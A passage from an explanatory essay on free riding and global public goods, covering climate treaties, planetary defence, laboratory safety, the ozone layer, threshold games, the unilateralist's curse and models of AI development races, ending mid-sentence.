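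If each country's own interest justifies only a small tax, the obvious remedy is for countries to agree to tax more. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked how much such agreements could achieve when no third party can enforce them. No country has to join, and any member can leave, so a treaty lasts only if each member does better inside it than outside.

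A simplified example in the spirit of his first model shows the difficulty. Suppose 100 identical countries each gain $1 billion from every unit of emissions cut anywhere. A country pays q²/2 billion dollars to cut q units, so each further unit costs more than the last. A country acting alone cuts one unit, because the next would cost more than the $1 billion it gets back. Treaty members also count one another's benefits, so each country in a treaty with k members cuts k units.

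If all 100 join, each cuts 100 units and ends up $5,000 billion better off than if nobody cut anything. If one country then leaves, the other 99 lower their cuts from 100 units each to 99, and the one that left cuts a single unit. It still gets almost all of the benefit but pays almost none of the cost, so its gain rises to about $9,800 billion. Every member has the same incentive to leave, so countries keep leaving until only three members remain. At that point a country gains nothing by leaving, because the other two would reduce their own cuts enough to cancel the saving.

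| Number of countries | Extra gain for each if all cooperate | Share of that gain a stable treaty achieves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $2bn | all |
| 10 | $40bn | 12% |
| 100 | $4,900bn | 0.1% |

The gain from full cooperation rises steeply with the number of countries, but the number willing to stay in the treaty remains three. That figure of three results from the simple cost and benefit curves. In Barrett's richer version, a treaty can attract many members, but mainly when they would gain little by cooperating.

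The other 99 countries could not credibly prevent this by threatening to go back to cutting one unit each if anyone left. Carrying out the threat would leave the deserter with about $100 billion instead of $5,000 billion, but it would also cost each of the 99 about $4,800 billion, so they would be better off continuing the treaty without the deserter. Barrett's second model, in which countries meet repeatedly, rules out threats that the others would rather renegotiate than carry out. The remaining punishments are mild and can hold a large group together only if the treaty requires little. In both models, when many countries share the resource, agreements hardly improve on what countries would do anyway.

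Barrett's model assumes that countries are identical and have no other dealings with one another. Real countries trade, and could use tariffs to punish a country that deserts a treaty at less cost to themselves. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett argued that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, and that tightening the generous emission limits of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol would achieve little without this. Kyoto had trouble with both, as the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew in 2011 when it was far from meeting its target. Trade restrictions could provide the missing penalty, as they did in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, but Barrett doubted that governments would see severe restrictions as credible or legitimate. He preferred separate, linked agreements for individual gases.

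### Emissions, pledges and the American withdrawals

Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which each sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Tol interprets the national pledges as a sign that governments are playing a non-cooperative game, in which they ignore the harm their emissions do to other countries.

The results so far are poor, though probably better than they would have been with no policy. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, estimated that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record 38.1 billion tonnes in 2025, about 1% more than the year before. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected 2.8°C of warming this century under existing policies, and between 2.3°C and 2.5°C if countries kept all their pledges. The Paris Agreement aims for well below 2°C. In September 2025 China, the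 largest emitter, made its first pledge of an absolute reduction, promising to cut its emissions to 7–10% below their peak by 2035.

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. It withdrew in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 under President Biden, and left again on 27 January 2026, a year after President Trump gave notice. Earlier that month Trump also ordered a withdrawal from the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty under which countries negotiated the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. Withdrawal takes effect one year after formal notice, so the United States cannot leave the convention before January 2027.

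Free riding explains part of this record, since a selfish country would welcome other countries' cuts and make few of its own. It explains recent American policy less well. A government that was only free riding would still count the climate damage to its own citizens, but according to the investor Garvin Jabusch, the EPA has lately based its regulatory decisions on estimates that imply no climate damage.

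### Winners and losers inside countries

Some political scientists think free riding is the wrong starting point for explaining climate policy. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) argue that climate policy follows distributive conflict, a struggle inside each country between those who would gain from it and those who would lose. Whatever other countries do, coal companies and their workers oppose a carbon tax because it threatens their income, and wind turbine makers favour one because it would raise theirs. On their account, policy changes when one side gains power over the other.

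"Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma" (Aklin and Mildenberger, 2020) reviews quantitative data, archives and interviews with senior policymakers for signs that governments held back on climate policy because they feared other countries would free ride. It finds little support for the strongest versions of that claim in many important cases. Governments adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did, and whether or not a treaty to deal with free riding was in force. Much of the evidence usually cited for free riding could be explained equally well by domestic conflict over climate policy.

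Several episodes follow this pattern. Finland, Norway and Sweden introduced carbon taxes in 1990 and 1991, before any international climate treaty existed. The European Union started its emissions trading system in 2005, four years after the United States had rejected Kyoto. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and abolished it in 2014 after a change of government. American membership of the Paris Agreement has changed with the party of the president. When the second American withdrawal took effect in January 2026, no other country had left the agreement.

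But in a prisoner's dilemma, doing nothing is each country's best choice whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to respond to the other. Likewise, in the treaty example, a country outside the treaty cuts one unit whether the members cut 3 units or 100. A simple model of free riding therefore predicts that countries will act without regard to what others do. Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg made this kind of reply in the same journal in 2023. The existence of some climate policy is not evidence against free riding either, because a selfish country still makes the cuts that benefit it more than they cost.

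If governments would behave the same way whatever others did, those who make this reply must give up the common claim that a country is waiting for its rivals to act first, or at least explain it with another model, such as an assurance game. In 1997, for instance, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that bound rich countries without also binding developing ones. This looks like a fear of free riders, but senators from coal and manufacturing states may also have been protecting industries at home, and we can't tell which from the vote alone.

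Survey experiments offer a cleaner test of how the public reacts. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger ran three such experiments in ten major emitting countries to see whether one government's pledge would increase support for ambitious policy in other countries. Unconditional pledges did, but pledges to act only if others also acted did not. People who only wanted to free ride would want their own country to do less when another promised to act, so this is evidence that the public is not purely selfish. It also shows that the public pays attention to foreign governments. However, support in a survey is only weak evidence that people would accept an actual tax.

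Domestic conflict and free riding can also work together. Most of the benefit of an American carbon tax goes to people who cannot vote in American elections, while American voters bear nearly all of the cost. If all the benefit stayed in the country, more voters and companies would have a reason to support the tax, and its supporters would win more often. Comparing actual policy with the domestic cost of carbon can help separate the two causes. If Ricke and colleagues are right that a tonne of carbon dioxide costs Americans $48, free riding can explain why the United States does not charge the global cost of $417, but it cannot explain why there is no federal carbon tax at all. Aklin and Mildenberger's account explains the lack of a tax better, because a well-organised industry can block a policy that would benefit the country as a whole.

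### Damage large enough to justify acting alone

New estimates of the damage pose a more radical challenge. Bilal and Känzig (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, conclude that a permanent rise of 1°C lowers world GDP by more than 20%, compared with 1–3% in earlier studies. If they are right, even the small part of the damage that falls on the United States would justify deep cuts in emissions.

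The difference comes from which temperature each study uses. Earlier studies typically compared hot and cold years within each country. To avoid blaming the weather for a world recession, they removed anything that affected all countries in the same year. But if a warm year worldwide harms every country at once, this step removes that harm too. Bilal and Känzig instead measure how GDP changes after an unexpected rise in the average temperature of the whole planet, including the oceans. Such natural swings come from volcanoes, the solar cycle and El Niño, a recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific.

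They separate unexpected changes in global temperature from its long-run trend and track GDP for ten years after each change. In data for 173 countries from 1960 to 2019, an unexpected rise of 1°C lowers world GDP per head by up to 14% (95% confidence interval 6–22%), with the largest fall after six years. In data for 43 countries going back to 1860, the largest fall is 18%. Because the extra warmth partly fades, they adjust for how long it lasts and estimate that a permanent rise of 1°C would lower GDP by 22% in the shorter data set and 34% in the longer one. Global warmth is followed by more extreme heat, drought, wind and rain, which account for about half of the effect. Local warmth predicts these extremes only weakly.

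Bilal and Känzig then put the damage into a standard model of economic growth. If the world is 3°C warmer than before industrialisation by 2100, GDP per head would be 53% lower than without further warming (confidence interval 29% to 77%). People could still be richer than today, because the loss is relative to an economy that keeps growing. The social cost of carbon comes to $1,207 a tonne (interval $399 to $2,015). When they run the same model with local temperatures, they get $149, which is not statistically different from zero. They argue that world GDP per head would now be over 20% higher if there had been no warming since 1960, and that nobody noticed such a large loss because warming came in small steps whose effects were hidden among the economy's ordinary ups and downs.

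The estimates have changed between versions. Lazarus discussed a first version with a social cost of $1,056 per tonne. By November 2024 the figure was $1,367, and the calculation of what single countries should do uses that version. There, a tonne costs the United States $226 and the European Union $216, or $22 and $28 when local temperatures are used.

Bilal and Känzig compare the domestic cost for the United States with the cost of cutting its emissions by 2050. They lower the domestic cost to $182 in present value because the cuts are gradual. At that price, it pays the United States to eliminate 86% of its emissions without help from others. The figure is 30% if damage is based on local temperature. The world's interest would justify cutting more than 86%, but only 14% would remain. Free riding therefore does less harm when damage is very high, as it does when safety is cheap, because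 even an actor with a small share of the loss wants most of the available protection.

This does not help small countries much. A country that bore 1% of a global cost of $1,207 per tonne would lose only about $12 per tonne. Bilal and Känzig accept that international coordination still matters for this reason. Their European result also uses the American cost curve, because they had no comparable one for Europe.

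The American result is also sensitive to the estimate of global cost. In the November 2024 version, the United States bears about 17% of that cost. If that share still holds, the latest global figure implies a domestic cost of about $200 a tonne, well above the average $80 cost of cutting a tonne, which supports acting alone. But the bottom of the confidence interval implies only about $66, so the average cut would not be worth making alone, although many cuts cost much less than the average.

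Critics doubt the central estimate. The Breakthrough Institute's *When Activist Research Contradicts the Consensus*, a response to the 2024 version, found it suspicious that nobody had reported so large an effect before, given how easy data on global temperature and GDP are to analyse. Bilal and Känzig can point out that most researchers deliberately removed the global effect. But there is only one global temperature series, which provides far less data than thousands of local ones. Bilal and Känzig also acknowledge that it is harder to rule out other worldwide causes.

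In *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, Curtin and Burgess argue that historical data cannot reliably reveal the economic damage from climate change at all. They tried to replicate three prominent studies, including Bilal and Känzig's. In Curtin's summary, Bilal and Känzig have to assume that a tenth of a degree of warming from El Niño does the same harm as a tenth of a degree from greenhouse gases. But El Niño changes rainfall and winds in its own way. Curtin and Burgess also found that the results from 1960 onwards, which Bilal and Känzig use to calculate the social cost, change when the analysis accounts for El Niño. The longer data set gives steadier results but leaves out many of the countries most exposed to climate change.

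This contradicts Bilal and Känzig's report that their estimates stay about the same when they remove El Niño and volcanic eruptions. The two pairs of researchers may disagree because they removed El Niño differently. Until others have repeated both tests, $1,207 is better treated as a possible value than as the best estimate. Curtin and Burgess think that nobody can measure the damage well and that the alternative estimates have similar faults, but they do not claim that the damage is small.

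Owen and Schneider, in *The Global Versus Local Identification of Macroeconomic Damages*, are more sympathetic. They accept that global temperature may capture shocks that local studies miss, such as disruption spreading through supply chains. But they object that a single global figure hides which places and industries suffer. Their institute is keeping its own methods, which rely on local data. They also note that *Nature* retracted another study with very high damage estimates after critics showed that an error in Uzbekistan's data had affected its global result.

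These disputes concern the size of the loss much more than the American share of it:

| Estimate | Cost to the world per tonne | Cost to the United States | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government, at a 3% discount rate | about $50 | about $7 | 14% |
| Ricke and colleagues | $417 | $48 | 12% |
| Bilal and Känzig, November 2024 | $1,367 | $226 | 17% |

The global cost differs by a factor of 27 between the first row and the last, but in every row more than four fifths of the harm falls on other countries. Bilal and Känzig's work is consistent with the second premise, that the actor bears only a small share of the loss. But it casts doubt on the inference that the actor will therefore do little, because a small share of an enormous loss can still be worth avoiding.

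### Cheap solar power and batteries

The same step becomes weaker when the cost of acting falls. Bilal and Känzig calculate that the United States could eliminate 23% of its emissions at no net cost even if warming did no harm, mostly by cleaning up part of its electricity and transport. These cuts involve no conflict between private and common interests. The estimate uses a cost curve from 2021, so the percentage may now be higher if equipment has become cheaper.

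Jabusch, citing the energy think tank Ember, reports that solar panel prices have fallen by 99.6% since the 1980s and battery cell prices by 99% since 1991. He also cites the International Energy Agency's finding that solar power contributed more than any other source to growth in the world's energy supply in 2025, and says that about one new car in four is now electric. Jabusch runs an investment firm built on the expectation that clean energy will prevail. Panel prices are also only part of the cost of reliable electricity, because a grid that depends on sunshine needs storage, transmission lines and some backup for long dark spells.

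Much of the fall in prices came from spending that also benefited other countries. Germany paid generous subsidies for solar power from 2000, when it was still expensive, and the growing market helped manufacturers everywhere learn to make panels more cheaply. German electricity customers paid for the subsidies, while the whole world got the cheaper panels. China later expanded production on a huge scale and profited from the exports, a gain it largely kept for itself. Neither country needed a binding treaty to do this.

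Cheap clean power has not yet brought global emissions down, partly because new solar plants have so far met growing demand more than they have replaced old coal plants. Jabusch thinks China, which accounts for about 95% of the net growth in fossil fuel demand since 2018, passed its peak in the first half of 2025. Half a year is too short to be sure. If the peak holds, falling costs and industrial policy will probably have done more to cause it than any penalty for harming other countries.

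The remaining emissions are harder to cut. Bilal and Känzig's cost curve rises steadily through building insulation, hydrogen and synthetic fuels, and passes $240 a tonne for machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air. A selfish country with a domestic cost of $7 or even $48 a tonne would stop cutting long before that point. Owners of existing coal plants and oil fields also lose money when clean power displaces fossil fuels, however cheap it is, and they can use their political influence to delay it.

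## When one or a few countries can provide safety for all

Carbon dioxide is hard to control partly because every country's emissions add to one total, which no country can reduce very far by itself. By contrast, one country could deflect an asteroid for everybody, and a single careless laboratory could undo the care that all the others take. How much safety self-interest produces therefore depends on how separate efforts combine, as well as on each country's share of the loss.

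Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what each person provides. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that it can instead be the smallest of the individual amounts, or the largest. Barrett applied similar categories to the world's problems in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Efforts can also add up but achieve nothing until their total reaches some minimum. The table shows what happens when three countries make efforts of 2, 3 and 7.

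| How efforts combine | Protection for everyone | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efforts add up | 12, the sum | Cutting carbon emissions |
| The best single effort protects everyone | 7, the largest | Deflecting an asteroid |
| The least careful actor sets the risk | 2, the smallest | Keeping a pathogen inside laboratories |
| Nothing is gained until a threshold is met | None, if the threshold is 15 | Staying short of a climate tipping point, beyond which the climate changes abruptly |

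When safety depends on the sum of all countries' efforts, as with cutting carbon emissions, self-interest produces some safety but too little. Hirshleifer showed that the shortfall tends to be smaller when the weakest effort determines everyone's safety. A country that lets its effort drop then lowers everyone's protection, including its own, and no other country can make up the difference. The shortfall tends to be larger when the best effort determines everyone's safety, because the other countries can stop trying once one has done the job. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested these predictions in laboratory games in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, and the results strongly confirmed them.

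### Deflecting an asteroid

Barrett is nevertheless confident that somebody would deflect a dangerous asteroid. In *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a short commentary in Resources, he imagines astronomers discovering a massive asteroid that will hit the Earth in 25 years and almost certainly wipe out humanity. He argues that a single country would have reason to pay for the whole mission, without any international agreement, and that the only real limit would be whether engineers could do it. The United States could afford such a mission, since $100 billion is about a third of one per cent of its annual output. NASA has already tested deflection on a small scale. In 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid that circles a larger one, and shortened its orbital period by about half an hour.

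Barrett's optimism is compatible with Hirshleifer's result, because the outcome depends on whether protection is worth its full cost to at least one country. Suppose a mission costs $10 billion and is worth $6 billion to each of 20 countries. The world would gain $110 billion from it, but no country would pay for it alone, and half a mission is useless. If the mission were instead worth $15 billion to each of two countries, either would pay if it were sure that the other would not. But each would prefer the other to pay, so both might wait. Neither problem is serious for an asteroid that will certainly kill everyone, because so much is at stake and the danger of waiting too long is so obvious.

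But most planetary defence has to happen before anyone knows of such an asteroid. At that stage a country is weighing the cost against a small chance of disaster, so self-interest justifies much less spending. Searching the sky is also closer to the case where countries' efforts add up, since telescopes in different places can find different objects. Barrett's example assumes 25 years of warning, which depends on the search programme that Congress ordered in 2005 and then funded poorly.

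### The least careful laboratory

Disease eradication is the clearest case in which the outcome depends on the country that does the least. More than a million people a year were dying of smallpox when the worldwide campaign against it began. Nearly all of them lived in poor countries, but rich countries also stood to gain, because eradication would let them stop using a vaccine that was costly and sometimes dangerous. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977. If health workers there had failed to isolate the patient and vaccinate his contacts, the disease might still exist.

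Self-interest was almost enough for eradication, because each country gained by doing its part as long as all the others did theirs, which makes eradication an assurance game. It can still fail if one government can't do its part, even if it wants to. Somalia's government fell in 1991, and in Resources Barrett doubted that the world could repeat the achievement. Polio has survived in the border region of Afghanistan and Pakistan for similar reasons. When a government can't do its part, other countries have a selfish reason to pay for the weakest country's programme.

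Dangerous biological research looks like the same kind of problem. Vision of Earth's *Cooperate or perish* puts biological weapons research in this class because a single country's programme could threaten everyone. Suppose ten laboratories work with a dangerous virus. Nine of them each have a 0.1% chance per year of letting it escape, and the tenth has a 5% chance. The chance of at least one escape in a year is about 5.9%. Making the nine careful laboratories perfectly safe would reduce it only to 5%, while making the tenth as careful as the others would reduce it to about 1%.

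The laboratories' incentives differ from those in the smallpox campaign, however. If one country keeps smallpox, everyone must go on vaccinating, and most of the benefit of the other countries' efforts is lost. Precautions at the other laboratories keep most of their value even when one laboratory is careless. In the example, they are wasted only if the tenth laboratory lets the virus escape, which happens in one year out of twenty. A laboratory that weighs the cost of care against its own share of the loss is therefore in much the same position as a carbon emitter, and trusting its neighbours won't by itself make it careful. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) analyses mixed cases of this sort, with Hirshleifer's rule as the extreme case.

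So self-interest is not enough to keep laboratories safe, unless accidents are so likely that one careless laboratory makes everyone else's care pointless. The weakest-link idea is a better guide to where money should go. A government whose own laboratories are already safe may protect its citizens best by paying for better equipment and training in another country.

### The ozone layer

Ozone depletion, like climate change, is a problem of addition, yet countries solved most of it. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, rise through the atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, and in 1990 they agreed to phase out several of them. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, attributes this success mainly to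 what American officials expected their own country to gain.

The EPA estimated the costs and benefits to the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars, both with the treaty and with the United States carrying out its terms alone:

| | United States acts alone | All parties act |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the United States | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 1,352 | 3,554 |

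If the United States had controlled CFCs on its own, it would have gained about $65 for every dollar it spent. Most of the benefit would have come from preventing skin cancer, which the EPA expected to kill more than five million Americans by 2165 if no country controlled CFCs.

These estimates of the benefits may be much too high. Sunstein notes that the EPA may have had an interest in showing that the treaty was desirable. His own rough global estimate, based on a Canadian study, is that the treaty would prevent only 333,500 skin cancer deaths by 2060. The shorter period explains part of the difference, but probably not all of it. But even if the benefits of acting alone were a tenth of the EPA's figure, they would still be more than six times the cost.

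Even so, acting alone would mostly have delayed the loss of ozone. The EPA projected that the ozone layer would shrink by 15.7% by 2050 with no controls and by 10.4% if only the United States acted. By 2100 the losses would be 50% and 49%, because other countries would by then be producing most of the CFCs. With the treaty, the loss in 2100 would be 1.2%. It was therefore in the United States' own interest to cut its emissions, and it stood to gain about $2,200 billion more by getting everyone else to do the same.

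American policy partly followed this logic. The United States used nearly half the world's CFCs in the mid-1970s. In 1978 the EPA banned them as propellants in nonessential spray cans, and American aerosol production fell by nearly 95% at little cost. From 1983 the government asked other countries to copy the ban, which would have protected Americans at almost no further expense. Reagan administration officials disagreed about going further until the President's Council of Economic Advisers concluded that the benefits far outweighed the costs. In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask the president for strong action.

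A government may not act even when the benefits to its country exceed the costs. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* objects that nationwide costs and benefits are a poor guide to what American politics will produce. In the ozone negotiations, the British government opposed strict controls for years, under heavy influence from Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest CFC producers. In the United States, the chemical company DuPont had also fought regulation. It came to support international limits in 1986, apparently after making progress on substitutes, for which a treaty would create a world market. This fits Aklin and Mildenberger's view that policy depends on who wins and loses inside each country. Cheap substitutes both lowered the national cost and turned an opponent into a supporter.

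Sunstein argues that a treaty was needed even though the United States gained by acting alone, because the case for acting was weaker elsewhere. European governments wanted only a freeze on emissions. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced over 90% of its CFCs. Some poorer countries also had less to gain, since the added risk of skin cancer falls mainly on light-skinned people. The treaty let developing countries increase their CFC use for ten years before they had to cut it, and rich countries set up a fund for them, initially of $400 million. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) observes that the benefits were large enough, compared with the costs, for rich countries to pay poorer ones to stay out of the industry.

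The treaty also restricted trade with countries that did not join. Without such a rule, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty, a risk DuPont warned about. The restrictions also reduced the incentive to free ride. Suppose a country saves $3 billion by staying outside, but loses half a billion dollars of trade for every member that refuses to deal with it. It stays out when there are five members, because it loses only $2.5 billion, but joins when there are seven, because staying out would lose it $3.5 billion. Once enough countries are in, all the rest want to join. The protocol could enter into force only after at least eleven countries, with two thirds of the world's consumption between them, had ratified it, so the first to ratify could be sure they would not be bound by it alone.

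Sunstein argues that protecting the ozone layer was never a prisoner's dilemma, because the United States and several other countries gained by cutting their emissions whatever other countries did. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, use the Montreal Protocol as an example of how trade restrictions can turn such a dilemma into an assurance game. The two accounts probably describe different countries. Self-interest was enough for the United States, while many poorer countries needed financial aid, the threat of trade restrictions, or both. By 2007, according to Sunstein, 183 countries had ratified the protocol and world emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95%. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

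### Games with a threshold

A threshold can, in theory, make selfish people cooperate. If ten people are carrying a boat that nine could not hold, each knows that letting go would drop it on everyone's feet, including their own. Climate change might be similar if scientists knew exactly what level of emissions would trigger a tipping point. Researchers have tested the idea in games that groups of people play for money.

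Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran a well-known game of this kind in 2008. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated part of it, describes the rules. Six players each received €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the organisers spent it on a newspaper advertisement about climate change, and the players kept whatever they had not contributed. If the fund fell short, the players lost what they had left with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version. Most groups missed the target, and only about half reached it even when the risk was 90%.

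A player who gave an equal share of the target, €20, kept €20 if the group succeeded. A player who gave nothing in a failed group could expect an average of €4 at a risk of 90%, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. A group that cared only about money therefore did best by failing at the lowest risk, while at 50% success and failure paid the same. Only the failures at 90% are evidence that people can't work together to avoid a disaster, and those players had no way to discuss a plan.

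Barrett and Dannenberg let players make non-binding proposals and pledges before contributing. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and divided them into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the rest €1 each. Each chip contributed paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15.

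When the threshold was known, a student had little reason to give less than an equal share, which was 15 chips and cost €6. If the other nine gave their shares, a student who gave nothing would save €6 but lose €15 and a little of the payment from the chips. Giving 15 chips was therefore a student's best choice if everyone else gave 15. A group could also get stuck with nobody giving anything, because no student could reach the threshold alone, but a round of pledges was enough for most groups to avoid this.

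In another version, the students knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely. Each extra chip in that range lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to the student who bought it, and the ordinary payment added €0.05. An expensive chip cost €1, so nobody had a selfish reason to buy one, though it was worth €2 to the group. Uncertainty about the threshold had therefore turned the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which was between €10 and €20 in the versions that tested it, did not have this effect.

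| What was uncertain | Groups that avoided the disaster | Average number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| The loss | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| The threshold | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 80 |

In the first version, each of the two failures happened because one student broke a pledge. When the threshold was known, 98% of students gave at least as much as they had promised. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82% gave less. Those groups proposed more than the groups with no uncertainty (166 chips on average, against 152) but contributed about half as much. They still gave far more than the zero that theory predicted. Over a third of these students bought exactly the ten cheap chips, which cost them little and helped the others.

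Reducing uncertainty about the threshold would help only if very little remained. With these payoffs, buying the last expensive chips is in a student's own interest only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips, instead of 100. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the amount of uncertainty and found that behaviour changed sharply near the level theory predicted. Self-interest could be enough to avoid a tipping point whose location was known precisely enough, but Barrett told Climate Central, a climate news and research organisation, that scientists can never get the uncertainty about real tipping points close to zero.

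The students played for the price of a meal, decided within one session, faced equal costs and could not end up worse off than when they arrived. Governments negotiating over emissions are not in that position, and countries differ enormously in wealth and in what they stand to lose. Inequality also changes how people play. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* gave players different starting sums and found that they shared the burden unfairly. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a similar game in which messages between players led to better results, but the committed free riders ignored them.

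Such games are a good way to isolate a cause. Barrett and Dannenberg's students played under the same rules except for what they knew about the threshold and the loss, so the difference between 18 successes in 20 and none in 20 almost certainly comes from doubt about the threshold. That is good evidence of how an incentive affects people who understand it. It is much weaker evidence of how often governments will fail, because a government may misunderstand its incentives or may respond to a powerful industry at home instead. The games also had no player rich enough to meet the target alone, and having such a player made asteroids and ozone easier.

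### When the most optimistic actor decides

Sometimes safety requires every country to refrain from doing something. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, reproduces a table in which Barrett calls this "mutual restraint" and gives nuclear non-proliferation as an example. Restraint is difficult when countries want the forbidden thing for themselves, but it can also fail when nobody is selfish.

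In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. All of them want what is best for the world. Nineteen conclude that spraying would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and goes ahead, cooling the planet for everybody. When any one of many well-meaning actors can act alone, the actor with the most favourable opinion of the project determines whether it happens, and that actor is likely to be mistaken. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

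Suppose the project is in fact harmful, and that each actor has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. If the actors make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one of N actors goes ahead is:

1 − 0.84^N

The chance that at least one actor makes the mistake is 16% with a single actor, 50% with four, 58% with five and 97% with twenty. It rises because more actors could make the mistake, not because any of them has become more reckless.

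Real cases seldom have such clear numbers, but Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but had not. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Charging an actor for the damage would do little about this problem, because the actor sincerely expects no damage. Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position defer to the group. If the five actors in the example took a majority vote and kept to it, the chance of going ahead would fall from 58% to about 3%. When a vote is impossible, each can demand a larger margin of benefit before acting, and the margin should grow with the number of others who could act. American microbiologists showed such restraint in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research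 on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until a conference at Asilomar the next year drew up safety guidelines.

Critics reply that the curse does damage only when the project is harmful. If it is beneficial, many independent actors make it more likely that someone will carry it out. A rule that lets any one of them block a project creates the opposite problem. If five regulators each have a 16% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 58%. Bostrom and colleagues accept both points and admit that history does not clearly favour conformity, since much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought he should not. The essay *The Unilateralist’s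 “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises this admission.

The reply is right about the model, but adding actors raises a bad project's chance of going ahead more than a good one's. Suppose half of all projects are harmful, the other half are equally beneficial, and each actor misjudges 16% of both kinds. With one actor, 16% of the harmful projects and 84% of the beneficial ones go ahead. With five, the figures are 58% and nearly 100%. The four extra actors therefore raise the share of harmful projects that go ahead by 42 percentage points, and the share of beneficial ones by only 16. They do more good than harm only if good projects are at least 2.6 times as common as bad ones, or do that much more good than the bad ones do harm. Most scientific research may well pass that test. An experiment that could start a pandemic is much less likely to, because one mistake could outweigh the benefits of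 a great many successes.

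## Races to build dangerous technology, and how they differ from emitting carbon

A power company that installs cleaner equipment loses some money but goes on selling electricity. A competitor in a race to build a dangerous technology stands to lose more by spending time on safety, because doing so can also put it behind its rivals, and much of the gain goes to whoever finishes first.

Suppose two companies each have an even chance of winning a market worth $100 billion. One of them could spend $1 billion on six months of tests that would lower the world's expected loss from a catastrophe by $15 billion. For the world, the tests are a bargain. But the delay would cut the company's chance of winning from 50% to 30%, which costs it another $20 billion in expectation. It would refuse the tests even if it bore the whole loss itself. In general, a racer buys a precaution only if:

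c + qV < sdL

This adds the term qV to the earlier test, in which a precaution costs c and lowers the actor's own expected loss by sdL. V is the value of coming first, and q is how much the precaution lowers the actor's chance of coming first. qV is not a loss to the world as a whole, because the prize that one company loses goes to the other.

Countries may also value rank for its own sake. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), whose title refers to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can, writes a country's security as:

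security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

The number ψ measures how much the country minds its rival's strength. The paper concludes that rivals of this kind all choose less safety than would be best for the world. Suppose ψ is 0.8 and two countries each have a capability of 100, so that each has a security of 20. If one slows down for the sake of safety and reaches only 90, its security falls to 10. If both slow down to 90, each has a security of 18. A country therefore loses 10 points of security if it slows down alone, but only 2 if its rival does the same. By contrast, a country that closes a coal-fired power station to cut carbon emissions loses about as much whether or not its neighbours close theirs.

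### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a simple model of an AI race that later researchers have often extended. It works as follows:

1. Each of n teams has an ability c, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first.
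4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions make no difference.

If a team wins and its AI works, it scores 1 and every other team scores 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. If there is a disaster, every team scores 0. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

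Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change given what the others do. Suppose all abilities are public and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing less than s − Δ, so its AI would work with a probability of at most about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking does not pay as long as:

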